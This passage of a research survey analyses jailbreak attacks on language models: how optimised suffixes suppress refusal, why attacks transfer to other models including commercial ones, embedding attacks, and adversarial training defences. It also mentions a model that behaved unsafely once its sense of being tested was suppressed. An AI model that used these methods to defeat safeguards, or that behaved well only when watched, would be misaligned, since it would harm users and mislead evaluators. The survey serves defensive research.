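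The attention account fits suffixes well, but a GCG attack can also succeed without dominating attention in this way. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) used GCG to optimise tokens placed before the request instead of after it. On Llama 2 7B, these prefixes succeeded on 35% of requests and suffixes on 40%. On Qwen2.5 7B, prefixes succeeded on 60% and suffixes on 45%. In most layers, attention during successful prefix attacks stayed mainly on the request. This does not directly contradict the result from Ben-Tov and colleagues, because the two papers measured different things. Eddoubi and colleagues measured attention from the opening of the reply, and Ben-Tov and colleagues measured contributions at the markers before it.

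### Suppressing the refusal direction

Subtracting a model's average state on harmless requests from its average state on harmful ones, as in activation steering, gives a refusal direction. Chat models usually refuse when their state has a large component along this direction. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) examined the eight attention heads (parallel parts of the attention step) that add most to this component. An adversarial suffix shifted these heads' attention from the request to the suffix, and their contribution to the refusal direction dropped sharply. Random suffixes did not have this effect. The attention and refusal accounts therefore seem to describe one process, in which the suffix draws attention away from the request and the signal that leads to refusal weakens.

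If this is how suffixes work, a search that aims at the refusal direction should find better ones. Huang and colleagues added a penalty to the loss for any component along it, summed over the layers:

$$L(x) = -(1-\beta)\log p(y \mid x) + \beta \sum_{h} (\hat r \cdot h)^2$$

Here $x$ is the request with its suffix, $\hat r$ is the refusal direction, and $h$ runs over the internal states at the last input token. They set the penalty weight $\beta$ to 0.75 and replaced the stock opening $y$ with the reply the model gives when the refusal direction is removed from its states. Mishra and colleagues' theorem that prompts almost never match a steered state does not rule this out, because the suffix only has to make one component small.

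With this loss, which they call IRIS, GCG's success rate on Llama 3 rose from 2% to 58%. They then tested the same suffixes on other models, using each suffix with the request it was made for.

| Model under attack | GCG | GCG with IRIS |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0% | 8% |
| Vicuna v1.5 | 12% | 82% |
| Mistral v0.1 | 44% | 90% |
| Mistral v0.2 | 8% | 90% |

The penalty accounts for most of the gain on Llama 3, since the success rate was already 50% with the stock opening. The search used only Llama 3's refusal direction, so the transfer suggests that the same text also suppresses refusal in the other models, though Llama 2 remained hard to attack.

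*Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) compared several versions of such a penalty on Llama 2 7B. Suppressing the direction at every layer and position worked better than suppressing it only at the single layer and position where it mattered most, so refusal probably does not depend on one place in the network. Larger models resisted these attacks, but the experiments had limited computing power, and a longer search might have succeeded.

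*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) studied refusal with sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal states into many separate features. GCG did not work on either of the two models, so the study used suffixes from a published collection. A few tokens in a suffix strongly influenced refusal and the features connected with it. Much of a suffix's effect may therefore come from a small number of tokens, although the evidence covers only two models.

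### What similar training contributes

These mechanisms explain how one suffix can work on many requests, because a model uses much the same refusal signal for all of them. For the suffix to work on other models too, those models must respond to the same text in similar ways, which they may do because they learned from similar data.

Zou and colleagues found that suffixes optimised on Vicuna transferred best to GPT-3.5. Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, so it is partly a copy of GPT-3.5, and they suspected that this explained the result. In image recognition, attacks transfer more easily between a model and its copies than between independent models. Zou and colleagues proposed testing the idea with similar copies of Claude and other models. In one comparison, suffixes optimised on Llama models fine-tuned on Claude's replies had the highest average success on a set of closed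 models. That average covers several targets, so it does not show whether copying Claude helps against Claude in particular.

Copying cannot be the whole explanation, because suffixes developed on Vicuna and Guanaco also worked on PaLM 2, and Huang and colleagues' suffixes developed on Llama 3 worked on several OpenAI models.

An older paper on other kinds of model, *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017), offers a more general account. It found that the inputs that fool a model fill a region of about 25 dimensions. The more dimensions two models' regions have, the more likely the regions are to overlap, and an input in the overlap fools both models. Tramèr and colleagues also found that the boundaries where different models change their answers lie close together. But they constructed cases where attacks do not transfer, so learning the same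 task does not guarantee transfer.

*Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) proposes that a model treats a nonsensical trigger string as if it were the harmful text that the string was optimised to produce. Measured by distance, the triggers lay closest to that text and to unseen text with a similar meaning. This is still a hypothesis, because closeness does not prove that the model processes the string and the text in the same way. If it is right, models that arrange meanings similarly should respond to the same strings.

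*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) tested a related prediction on 20 open models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters, or 380 pairs counting both directions. It compared models by running 10,000 ordinary prompts through each and finding, for every prompt, the 100 other prompts whose internal states were closest to its own. Two models count as similar if these lists overlap, even if the models use different coordinates.

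A fixed set of jailbreaks transferred well between every pair of highly similar models. Strong jailbreaks also transferred well between some pairs with low similarity, so similarity helps but is not necessary. This evidence is correlational, and similar models may also have had similar safety training, which could explain some of the transfer.

Whether an attack transfers can depend more on how well the target model is defended than on its similarity to the model the attack was built on. Eddoubi and colleagues optimised suffixes on five models and tried them on the others. They counted an attack as successful if its tokens worked either before or after the request. Attacks from other models succeeded 52% to 73% of the time on Vicuna and never on Llama 2. Suffixes from DeepSeek's 7B chat model worked on 12% of requests to that model and on 61% of requests to Vicuna.

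### Why text transfers and vectors do not

Each model converts a text into its own coordinates, while the vectors from an embedding-space attack fit only the model that the attacker optimised them on. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, work out how much of an attack survives a change of coordinates in a simple case. A network turns an input $x$ into an internal vector $\phi(x)$ of $H$ numbers and outputs $w \cdot \phi(x)$. A second network has the internal vector $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the output weights $Q^{\top}w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix. The two networks give the same output for every input:

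$$(Q^{\top}w) \cdot (Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

Any change to the input therefore has the same effect on both networks. But if an attacker adds $\delta$ to each network's internal vector, the first network's output changes by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot Q\delta$.

For a given length, the most effective $\delta$ on the first network points along $w$. Its effect on the second network is $\cos\theta$ times as large, where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. If $Q$ is a random rotation or reflection, this factor averages zero and has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{H}$, which is 1/64 for $H = 4{,}096$. Half the time the attack pushes the second network's output the wrong way, and the chance that it keeps at least a tenth of its strength is below three in a billion.

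Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real models differ by more than a rotation, so they also ran experiments. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Pixel changes made for one network worked almost as well on the others, but changes to internal states mostly did not transfer. Changes to the first layer's states sometimes did, possibly because the networks had not yet diverged much there.

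For language models, Gupta and colleagues optimised 80 soft-prompt vectors on one model and put them into others of the same width, where they had almost no effect. The attack was also unreliable on the model it was optimised on and varied a lot between random seeds, which Gupta and colleagues say limits their conclusions.

The vectors did transfer between closely related models. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved copies during training, giving 13 models including the original. Attacks developed on one often worked equally well on another. For the same text, the internal states of any two of these models pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models.

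A second measure, CKA, compares how the states for different texts relate to one another and ignores rotations. Some pairs of independent models scored as high as 0.99, about the same as the fine-tuned relatives. This fits the rotation argument, since two models can organise texts in nearly the same way but use unrelated coordinates. A raw vector transfers only if the coordinates match too. Someone who optimises vectors on an open model can therefore probably reuse them on fine-tuned versions of it.

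### The puzzle of images

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested more than 40 models that accept images and text, and found it very hard to make one image that jailbreaks many of them. This is surprising because any image model can read the pixels an attack changes, so image attacks would be expected to transfer as text attacks do. Attacks partly transferred between models that started from identical weights and differed only in further training or additional data.

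Gupta and colleagues attribute this to how these models process images. A component called a projector converts the image encoder's output into vectors for the language model, and different models' projectors produced dissimilar vectors for the same pictures. Text suffixes transferred much better in the same family of models. Gupta and colleagues used GCG to find suffixes on two models at a time and tried them on 14 others, where success ranged from 0% to 100%. The attack also transferred when they skipped the encoder and projector and optimised vectors that go straight into the language model.

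This explanation stretches the meaning of "representation space", since an image is also ordinary input data. If images are treated as input data, image jailbreaks should have transferred between models as pixel attacks on classifiers did. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* suggests that an image may give the search so many numbers to adjust that it settles on a solution that works only on one model. Transfer also depends on the attack's goal. The image attacks that transferred to commercial models only made them misdescribe a picture, which does not require a model to stop refusing.

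### Transfer to newer models

Recent papers report high transfer rates, although the models they attacked are older than the strongest models of late 2026. Huang and colleagues combined IRIS with AutoDAN, a search that starts from a handwritten jailbreak. They took the suffix from Llama 3 that worked best on one set of 50 requests and sent it with 50 new ones. It succeeded on 76% of the new requests with GPT-4o and, among reasoning models, on 48% with o1-preview and 66% with o3-mini. Plain GCG suffixes reached 2% on GPT-4o.

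Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, optimized single GCG suffixes on Llama 2 7B and tested them on seven other models, using three random seeds. Their own method runs many short searches and continues the most promising ones, instead of spending all the steps on one long search.

| Model under attack | GCG | Many short searches |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (used in the search) | 43.7% | 78.7% |
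| Mistral 7B | 79.0% | 93.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 73.8% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 72.2% | 86.0% |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 49.8% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 44.8% | 56.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 43.3% | 80.5% |
| Gemma 7B | 5.8% | 7.2% |

The suffixes succeeded more often on several other models than on the one that produced them. These rates include any requests that a model would have answered without a suffix, while Meade and colleagues subtracted such requests. The low rate for Gemma 7B agrees with their result.

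Lian, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack*, argue that nonsensical suffixes work only on the model used in the search, and that readable prompts with a clear meaning should transfer better. Their method accepts any reply with the intended meaning instead of requiring one fixed opening. It reached an average success rate of 99.7% on 26 open models, and they extended their tests to GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. Their claim about nonsensical suffixes is too strong, given Xiao and colleagues' results. Huang and colleagues' results with two searches were mixed. On GPT-4o, the AutoDAN version, which starts from readable text, did much better than the GCG version, at 76% against 22%. On a version of Llama 3 with circuit breaking, the GCG version did better, at 74% against 46%.

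### How the judge and the requests change the figures

Even for one attack on one product, published rates differ widely. Three of these papers tried GCG suffixes from open models on GPT-3.5.

| Paper | Model in the search | Requests | Judge | One suffix | Several tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Vicuna and Guanaco | 388 from AdvBench | Any reasonable attempt to comply counts | 47.4% | 86.6% (up to 4 suffixes) |
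| Huang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 50 from AdvBench | Llama Guard 2 | 20% | 70% (50 suffixes) |
| Xiao and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 200 from HarmBench | HarmBench's classifier | 43.3% | not tested |

The papers also used different versions of GPT-3.5, so no single factor explains the gaps. AdvBench, Zou and colleagues' collection of requests, contains many near-duplicates, and 25 of its requests mention bombs. A suffix that works on one of these probably works on many others, which makes it look more universal than it is. Meade and colleagues therefore used a more varied subset of 50 requests.

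Huang and colleagues also tested their best suffixes on HarmBench, using its own judge. The attack success rate on GPT-3.5 barely changed, from 90% on AdvBench to 88%, but it fell from 76% to 56% on GPT-4o and from 52% to 26% on GPT-4. Because both the requests and the judge changed, the comparison cannot show how much each affected the results. A filter also blocked some prompts before they reached o1, and the rates for that model would probably have been higher without it.

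Automatic judges also miss successful attacks. Huang and colleagues found that their judge sometimes failed to flag harmful replies in foreign languages or in code. Their own suffixes occasionally led to such replies, and the judge missed harmful replies two to three times as often for these suffixes as for older attacks. Using a model as the judge instead of searching for stock refusal phrases removes some errors but adds others, and the new errors can favour one attack over another.

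## What robustness in embedding space says about robustness to prompts

Measuring how often prompts can break a model is slow, and the result depends on the search method, the requests tested and the judge that scores the responses. An attack on the embeddings takes a few seconds, so developers would like to test or train a model with embedding attacks and draw conclusions about its robustness to prompts.

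### Every prompt is also a sequence of vectors

Write $E(p)$ for the embeddings of a prompt $p$, and $P(\text{harm} \mid z)$ for the probability that a model gives a harmful reply to the input vectors $z$. Since $E(p)$ is always one of the possible choices of $z$,

$$\max_{p} P(\text{harm} \mid E(p)) \;\le\; \max_{z} P(\text{harm} \mid z).$$

If no input vectors could get a harmful reply from a model, no prompt could either. This inference is valid, but it is hard to find a model it applies to. Schwinn and colleagues' unbounded embedding attack broke every model in their comparison, including a version of Llama 3 with circuit breaking that the automated prompt attacks never broke. The success rate of embedding attacks is only an upper bound on that of prompt attacks, so when it is close to 1, it puts almost no limit on how often prompt attacks succeed.

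Real tests cover only a small region around one input, or the vectors a search tries before it stops. When a search fails, better vectors may still exist. Even if a test covers a whole region, the inequality holds only for the prompts inside that region.

In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) proves a related bound for systems that make a decision, such as a model that picks the better of two answers. If small changes to the input leave the decision the same with probability 0.98, attacks limited to such changes succeed at most 2% of the time. The proof does not cover attacks that change the input more, so for those Maloyan uses a model fitted to data instead.

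### The distance between tokens

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) computes guarantees that hold for every input in a box, where each number in each input vector may move by up to $\varepsilon$. The paper tests this method on BERT-tiny, a very small model with 128 numbers per embedding. For 95 of 100 sentences, the method guaranteed that the model's classification would not change with $\varepsilon = 0.002$.

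They also compared all 30,522 embeddings in the model's vocabulary, measuring the distance between two tokens by the largest difference in any one coordinate. The closest pair is 0.030 apart. For half of the tokens, the nearest neighbour is at least 0.106 away.

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the box would have to be 30 times as wide to reach the nearest neighbour of the most crowded token, and about 100 times as wide for a typical one. The certified region therefore contains only one prompt, the original sentence. The certificate covers an attacker who can change the vectors directly, but only slightly, and it would also cover small numerical errors in the embeddings. It does not cover changing even one word. The team acknowledges this and notes that earlier work on verifying transformers made the same choice.

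Making the box larger does not solve the problem. Certification already gets harder with larger models, and for GPT-2 the team could guarantee the next token for only 20 of 50 inputs at $\varepsilon = 0.002$. A box wide enough to include other prompts would also contain a huge number of vectors that match no token. In a chat model, some of those vectors would probably break refusal, in which case no certificate of refusal for the whole box could be correct.

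The gap between vectors and tokens is easy to overlook in a theoretical argument. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, start from the observation that a tiny change to a model's weights, in the worst direction, ruins its behaviour. Write $W$ for the embedding table and $x$ for a token's one-hot vector, so that $Wx$ is the token's embedding. Because $W$ can produce every vector of the right width, any harmful change $\delta_W$ to the table has a matching change $\delta_x$ to the input:

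$$(W + \delta_W)\,x = W(x + \delta_x)$$

This argument explains why embedding attacks exist, but they also take it to explain why jailbreaks work. That would require a further step from $x + \delta_x$ to a real token, because $x + \delta_x$ is an arbitrary list of numbers instead of a one-hot vector and need not match any token.

### Training on embedding attacks

The adversarial training algorithm R2D2 trained models against GCG suffixes, but the search over tokens made training very slow. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) trained against embedding attacks instead, a method they call continuous adversarial training (CAT), and tested whether the resulting models also resisted prompt attacks.

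Each harmful request $x$ comes with a harmful reply $\hat y$ and a refusal $y$. The algorithm first looks for changes $\delta$ to the request's embeddings that make the harmful reply as probable as possible:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \varepsilon} \; \log p_\theta(\hat y \mid E(x) + \delta)$$

It takes ten steps of the kind Schwinn and colleagues used, but keeps the change to each vector within $\varepsilon$. For Mistral, Llama 2 and Zephyr, an open chat model based on Mistral, that limit was between 5% and 7.5% of the average length of an embedding. The algorithm then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower

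$$\log p_\theta(\hat y \mid E(x)+\delta^*) \;-\; \log p_\theta(y \mid E(x)+\delta^*) \;-\; \log p_\theta(y' \mid x'),$$

with a fixed weight on each term. This makes the harmful reply less probable under attack and the refusal more probable. The last term trains the model to give a good answer $y'$ to an ordinary request $x'$. Without it, a model could do well by refusing everything. Ordinary examples made up seven-eighths of the training data.

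One attack takes 20 passes through the model in CAT, compared with 2,570 in R2D2. Training took 234,000 passes in total for CAT and about 166 million for R2D2, although R2D2 also trained for more steps with larger batches.

Xhonneux and colleagues then tried prompt attacks that they had not used in the training. One of them, PAIR, uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly, based on the target's replies. The table gives success rates on 40 requests before and after training.

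| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% |
| Phi-3-mini | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | 75% → 5% | 60% → 0% | 87.5% → 10% |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.5% → 5% | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

GCG became much less effective on every model, while PAIR still worked well on two of them. The embedding attacks seem to have caused the gain in robustness. When Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma and Phi-3-mini with similar losses but no attacks, GCG's success rate changed by at most 2.5 percentage points, or one request.

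An embedding attack without a limit still broke every trained model. These models nevertheless resist GCG far better than before, so failing the strictest embedding test is only weak evidence about their robustness to prompts.

The paper also suggests using embedding attacks to estimate robustness to GCG. Across versions of Gemma trained with different settings, the losses reached by an embedding attack and by GCG had a correlation of 0.99. The reported p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation that high would give with only four data points, and four versions of one small model are weak support for a general rule.

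Some of the apparent safety depended on how requests were phrased. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed this in both their own models and the R2D2 model, and the harmful requests in the training data were mostly commands. R2D2 refused to tell a story when commanded to, but agreed when asked politely. It also answered a dangerous request phrased politely. It answered 42.5% of 40 harmless requests worded as commands, while the Zephyr and Mistral models trained on embedding attacks answered 99% to 100%.

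### Why a small region can help

The changes CAT permits to a token's embedding are so small that the region they cover probably contains no other token. It is not obvious why training on these changes should help against a suffix made of entirely different tokens.

Fu and Wang look for an answer in a toy problem. A simplified transformer sees $N$ solved examples of a linear equation and predicts the answer to a new one. During training, an adversary shifts the embeddings of the examples by up to $\epsilon$. At test time, the adversary instead changes the last $M$ examples themselves by up to $\rho$ each, before the model embeds them. This stands in for an adversarial suffix. The expected error is then at most on the order of

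$$\left(1 + \frac{M\rho^2}{N^2}\right)\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4}$$

plus a constant, where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches vectors in different directions. A larger $\epsilon$ in training lowers the bound. If every singular value is 1, raising $\epsilon$ from 0 to 1 halves the fraction, and raising it to 2 divides it by 17.

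The toy problem's inputs are lists of real numbers, which the test-time adversary can change by any small amount, and the embedding step multiplies them by a matrix. The theorem shows that robustness can carry over from one continuous space to another. A user writing a prompt instead chooses from a fixed list of tokens, and the evidence for that case is still experimental.

Fu and Wang also trained six chat models with CAT. GCG's success rate fell on all of them, for example from 84.6% to 12.6% on Vicuna 7B and from 41.0% to 23.6% on Llama 2 7B. The models also became less useful. Another language model compared their answers to everyday requests with those of an older reference model, and the share of their answers it judged better fell from 91.0% to 15.8% for Mistral 7B and from 76.9% to 36.7% for Vicuna. In Xhonneux and colleagues' experiments, scores on multiple-choice tests had fallen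 by only a few points, which shows how poorly such tests measure the quality of a chat model's answers.

Based on the bound, Fu and Wang added a penalty on the spread of the singular values to keep them close together. The rate of better answers rose to 65.1% for Vicuna and 29.1% for Mistral, with slightly less protection against most attacks. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell from 45.7% to 29.7%.

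### Disturbing the internal states

Latent adversarial training takes the same approach, but adds the disturbance $\delta$ to the internal states $h_\ell$ at one or more layers instead of to the embeddings. It then trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. An early version did not aim the disturbance at any particular output, but later versions aim it at a harmful reply, as CAT does.

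Jiang and Haghtalab prove that, in the usual type of transformer, the layers up to $\ell$ can produce any sequence of states from some sequence of input vectors. An unlimited attack on the embeddings can therefore achieve anything that an unlimited attack on the states can. When the size of the changes is limited, the two attacks cover different regions, because a small change at layer 10 may correspond to a large change at the input. Neither region necessarily contains any state that a prompt can produce, other than the one at its center.

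Latent adversarial training has had uneven results. In *MIXAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) used it to train two versions of Zephyr 7B. At least one attack succeeded on 97.5% of harmful requests against the first version and 52.5% against the second. But the second version answered only 45% of a set of harmless requests, and its score on an easy science test fell from 81.0% to 31.7%. A published Llama 3 8B model trained by this method did better, with attacks succeeding on 40% of harmful requests, but the rate was 67.5% when the team tried to reproduce the model with the public code. Mishra and colleagues found that a defence of this kind can hold against a prompt attack and still fail against steering.

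### Combining text and vectors

MixAT, the method that gives Dékány and colleagues' paper its name, starts each embedding attack from a different place. A language model first rewrites the harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies. The algorithm then searches for a small change to the embeddings of the rewritten request, so the set of training attacks is

$$\{\, E(x') + \delta \;:\; x' \text{ is a rewriting of } x,\ \lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \varepsilon \,\}.$$

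Half of the training batches use rewritten requests and the other half use the originals.

The researchers tested each model on 40 harmful requests from HarmBench, asking each one plainly and with six kinds of prompt attack. Their main measure is the share of requests for which at least one of these seven methods succeeded. This comes closer to what a determined attacker could do than an average over attacks would, because different attacks often succeed on different requests.

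| Training | Zephyr 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Embedding attacks only | 67.5% | 82.5% | 92.5% | 82.5% |
| Rewritten requests only | 77.5% | 70% | 85% | 100% |
| Embedding attacks on rewritten requests | 15% | 25% | 15% | 7.5% |

Each kind of training left the model vulnerable to different attacks. When Zephyr was trained only on embedding attacks, GCG succeeded on 12.5% of requests and AutoDAN on none, but PAIR succeeded on 55%. When it was trained only on rewritten requests, PAIR succeeded on 15%, but GCG succeeded on 55% and handwritten jailbreaks on 57.5%. Training on both kinds in separate batches lowered the combined rate to 22.5%, and starting the embedding attack from the rewritten request lowered it to 15%.

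Combining them took no more computing time than CAT. Dékány and colleagues estimate that training Zephyr cost about $11 with their method, $20 with CAT and $192 with R2D2. Including GCG suffixes in a tenth of the training mix raised the cost to about $80 and lowered the combined success rate to 7.5%. The researchers had to update the attacks as the model changed. When they instead prepared all the attacks in advance, using Llama 3 as it was before adversarial training, the combined rate rose from 25% to 52.5%.

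These models also refused more harmless requests. On a test of 250 questions that merely sound dangerous, Llama 3 8B answered 98% before training, 48.4% after CAT and 40% after MixAT. Part of the drop in attack success therefore comes from the models refusing more often in general.

### Ordinary requests that the training missed

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, explain such gaps by separating two things that robustness requires. A model should resist the worst change near each request, and it should do so for every request people might make:

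$$R = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \, \text{loss}(E(x)+\delta)\right]$$

Here $q$ is the true distribution of harmful requests and $\Delta$ is the set of allowed changes. Embedding attacks deal with the maximum inside the brackets. The average outside the brackets covers all the ways to word a request, but training replaces it with an average over a few hundred examples. A translation of a request, or the same request in the past tense, may lie far from all of those examples.

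The team used a diffusion language model to find such requests. Ordinary models predict a reply from a prompt, but this kind learns prompts and replies together and can fill in either. Given a harmful reply, it writes natural prompts that might have led to it. The table gives success rates for these prompts and for GCG on Llama 3 8B.

| Training | GCG | Prompts from the diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
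| None beyond the original | 39% | 98% |
| CAT | 4% | 88% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 94% |
| Circuit breaking | 3% | 92% |
| MixAT with GCG suffixes | 4% | 77% |

Anyone who tested these defences with GCG alone would have concluded that they worked. In Dékány and colleagues' own tests, attacks on Llama 3 had a combined success rate of only 15% against MixAT with GCG suffixes. The two experiments used different requests and judges, but the new attack probably explains most of the gap.

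In Hu and colleagues' version of CAT, the embedding changes had no maximum length, only a limited number of search steps, so the region's size does not explain the failure. The model had learned to resist the changes that the search could find near the training requests, but natural requests elsewhere still got through.

Their remedy generates 16 such prompts for each harmful behaviour and applies embedding attacks to them during training. The success rate of the diffusion model's prompts fell to 32% on Llama 3 8B and 14% on Qwen2.5 14B. This comparison favours the new method, since the test prompts came from the same kind of generator as the training prompts. Against a version trained without embedding attacks, the generated prompts succeeded only 23% of the time, but an attack that tries many random variations of a request succeeded 88% of the time. With embedding attacks in the training,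 the random-variation attack's success rate was 0%.

For other goals, training with embedding attacks may not help. *SecPO* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to ignore instructions that an attacker had planted in documents. Training on fixed written examples left an attack success rate of 1.8%. Six versions of training with embedding attacks, which varied where the changes were made and how long the search ran, left rates of 2.2% to 7.0%. The 1.8% baseline left little room for improvement, and the comparison used only one model. The rest of the paper's experiments used text attacks, partly because real attackers in this setting supply text.

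### Predicting the result of a full test

Developers can use embedding attacks for evaluation rather than training, as a quick substitute for a compute-intensive set of prompt attacks. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) examined how well this works on 33 open models. About a third of these were versions of Llama 3 8B that they had trained for different numbers of steps with circuit breaking or a form of continuous adversarial training.

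As the standard of comparison, they combined six prompt attacks, including GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a set of handwritten jailbreaks. For each of 300 harmful requests, they tried 727 different prompts on each model, more than 7 million attempts in all. They counted a request as broken if any of its prompts produced a reply that two judge models both rated harmful. This took 1,731 seconds per request on one GPU, or about 4,800 GPU-hours for all the models.

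They compared three fast methods with this standard. An embedding attack took about five seconds per request. Starting the model's reply with agreement took one second, as did sending the request unaltered.

A method that takes little compute can be informative about the full test in two ways. A rank correlation measures whether it puts the models in the same order as the full test, and a linear correlation measures whether the two sets of success rates lie along a straight line. Suppose that plain requests succeed on three models 0.5%, 1% and 3% of the time, and that the attacks in the full test succeed 20%, 60% and 90% of the time. The rank correlation is perfect because the order is the same, but the points do not lie along a straight line.

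The experiment showed something like this. Across model families, plain requests had the highest rank correlation with the full test, at 0.94, compared with 0.79 and 0.90 for the other two methods. But plain requests worked less than 5% of the time except on the weakest models, so their success rates were a poor guide to the size of the full test's result. The embedding attack and the forced opening predicted that size better. The highest linear correlation that Beyer and colleagues highlight, 0.87, is apparently for the embedding attack.

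The number of requests also matters. If plain requests succeed 1% of the time, there is a 61% chance that a test with 50 of them will produce no successes, in which case it can't distinguish a robust model from a slightly weaker one. With 300 requests, that chance falls to 5%. The embedding attack succeeds more often, so it ranked models better than plain requests did when there were fewer than 50 requests.

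An embedding attack can be too strong to serve as a proxy for prompt attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues' unbounded attack drove the loss to zero on every model, adversarially trained or not, so it could not rank them by robustness. A useful proxy needs a limit on the size of the changes or on the length of the search.

### Ranking models, finding weak defences and predicting rates

The evidence for ranking is strongest when the models are versions of one another. A developer who trains a defence has to decide when to stop, and testing every saved version with six prompt attacks would take far too much compute. When Beyer and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with circuit breaking for between 1 and 300 steps, the results of all three low-compute methods generally rose and fell with those of the full test. Hu and colleagues later used similar checks to choose which models to evaluate in full. Embedding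 attacks are a reasonable choice when few test requests are available. With a few hundred, sending the requests unaltered ranks models at least as well and takes less compute. Beyer and colleagues caution that larger models and other attacks still need testing.

An embedding attack that exposes a weak defence is most useful as a reason to look further. If a short, limited search breaks a model that is supposed to refuse, the defence has a gap in its internal behaviour that a prompt might also exploit. Testing whether one does requires prompt attacks, and Schwinn and colleagues' results with circuit breaking show that the two kinds of attack can give very different results. Passing an embedding test does not show that a model is robust to prompts either, since CAT trained Llama 3 against exactly such attacks and ordinary-sounding prompts still broke it on 88% of requests.

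Predicting a success rate is the most demanding use of the proxy. It requires running both tests on a group of models, fitting a line, and assuming that the new model lies on it. A linear correlation of 0.87 leaves about a quarter of the variation between models unexplained. Models trained on embedding attacks are especially likely to deviate from the line, because that training improves the proxy score directly. The line also predicts success only for the six attacks that Beyer and colleagues ran, none of which resembles a diffusion model writing natural requests on demand.

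## Judging how vulnerable a deployed model is

An embedding attack can test a model in seconds, but how well the result indicates risk depends on what people can send to the model. A successful attack is direct evidence of a weakness in a model with public weights, but only a hint of one in a model that people can use only through a chat window.

### What counts as evidence

| How people reach the model | Direct evidence of a weakness | Only a reason to look further |
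|---|---|---|
| Text sent to a hosted service | A text prompt that works on the service with its filters running | Embedding attacks, steering, and prompts that have worked only on other models |
| Text, images or audio sent to a hosted service | The same, plus altered images or recordings that work when sent through the service | Vectors that a tester sets directly, past the encoder |
| Embeddings sent to a server | Any vectors that the server accepts | Steering of the internal states |
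| Downloaded weights | Prompts, embeddings, steering, forced openings and fine-tuning | Attacks that have worked only on other models |

The table sorts attacks by the input the model receives, so a text prompt counts as a text attack even if a developer found it using the gradients of its own hosted model.

Mishra and colleagues conclude from their work on steering that evaluators should test prompts and internal interventions separately. They cite Anthropic's tests of its Claude 4.5 model to show how far the results can differ. In standard safety tests, the model gave almost no unsafe responses. When Anthropic steered its internal states to suppress signs that it recognised a test, unsafe behaviour increased, with a misalignment rate of 8% in one trial. Users of the hosted model can't steer it this way, so the 8% doesn't measure how often prompt attacks succeed. But steering can help show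 whether a model behaves well only because it notices that someone is testing it, which is hard to determine with prompts alone. Claude 4.5 is older than the strongest models of late 2026.

When a model's weights are open, its refusals in a chat window offer little reassurance, since anyone can remove the system prompt and filters or retrain the model. Mishra and colleagues also cite Wallace and colleagues (not the 2019 paper on triggers), who estimated the worst-case misuse of open models by maliciously fine-tuning them in high-risk fields and measuring what they could do.

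### Why a failed search proves little

If a search finds no working prompt, either the model is robust or the search is weak. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, devised a way to tell which is true. They first ran two automatic searches, ARCA and GBDA, which could change up to 30 tokens of the user's text to try to make a model write a few tokens of abuse. With the changed tokens placed after the question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, 61% on a LLaMA chat model without safety training, and only 8% on Vicuna, which had received some.

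The researchers then tested both searches on problems they knew had solutions. They took passages from Wikipedia, put up to a million different token strings in front of each, and recorded which token GPT-2 wrote next. After "Barack", for example, GPT-2 almost always writes "Obama", but if the earlier text has just opened a bracket, it may close the bracket instead. They chose rare continuations of this kind, with a probability of about one in a million, as the targets. Brute force had already found a string that produced each target, so any search that found none had failed.

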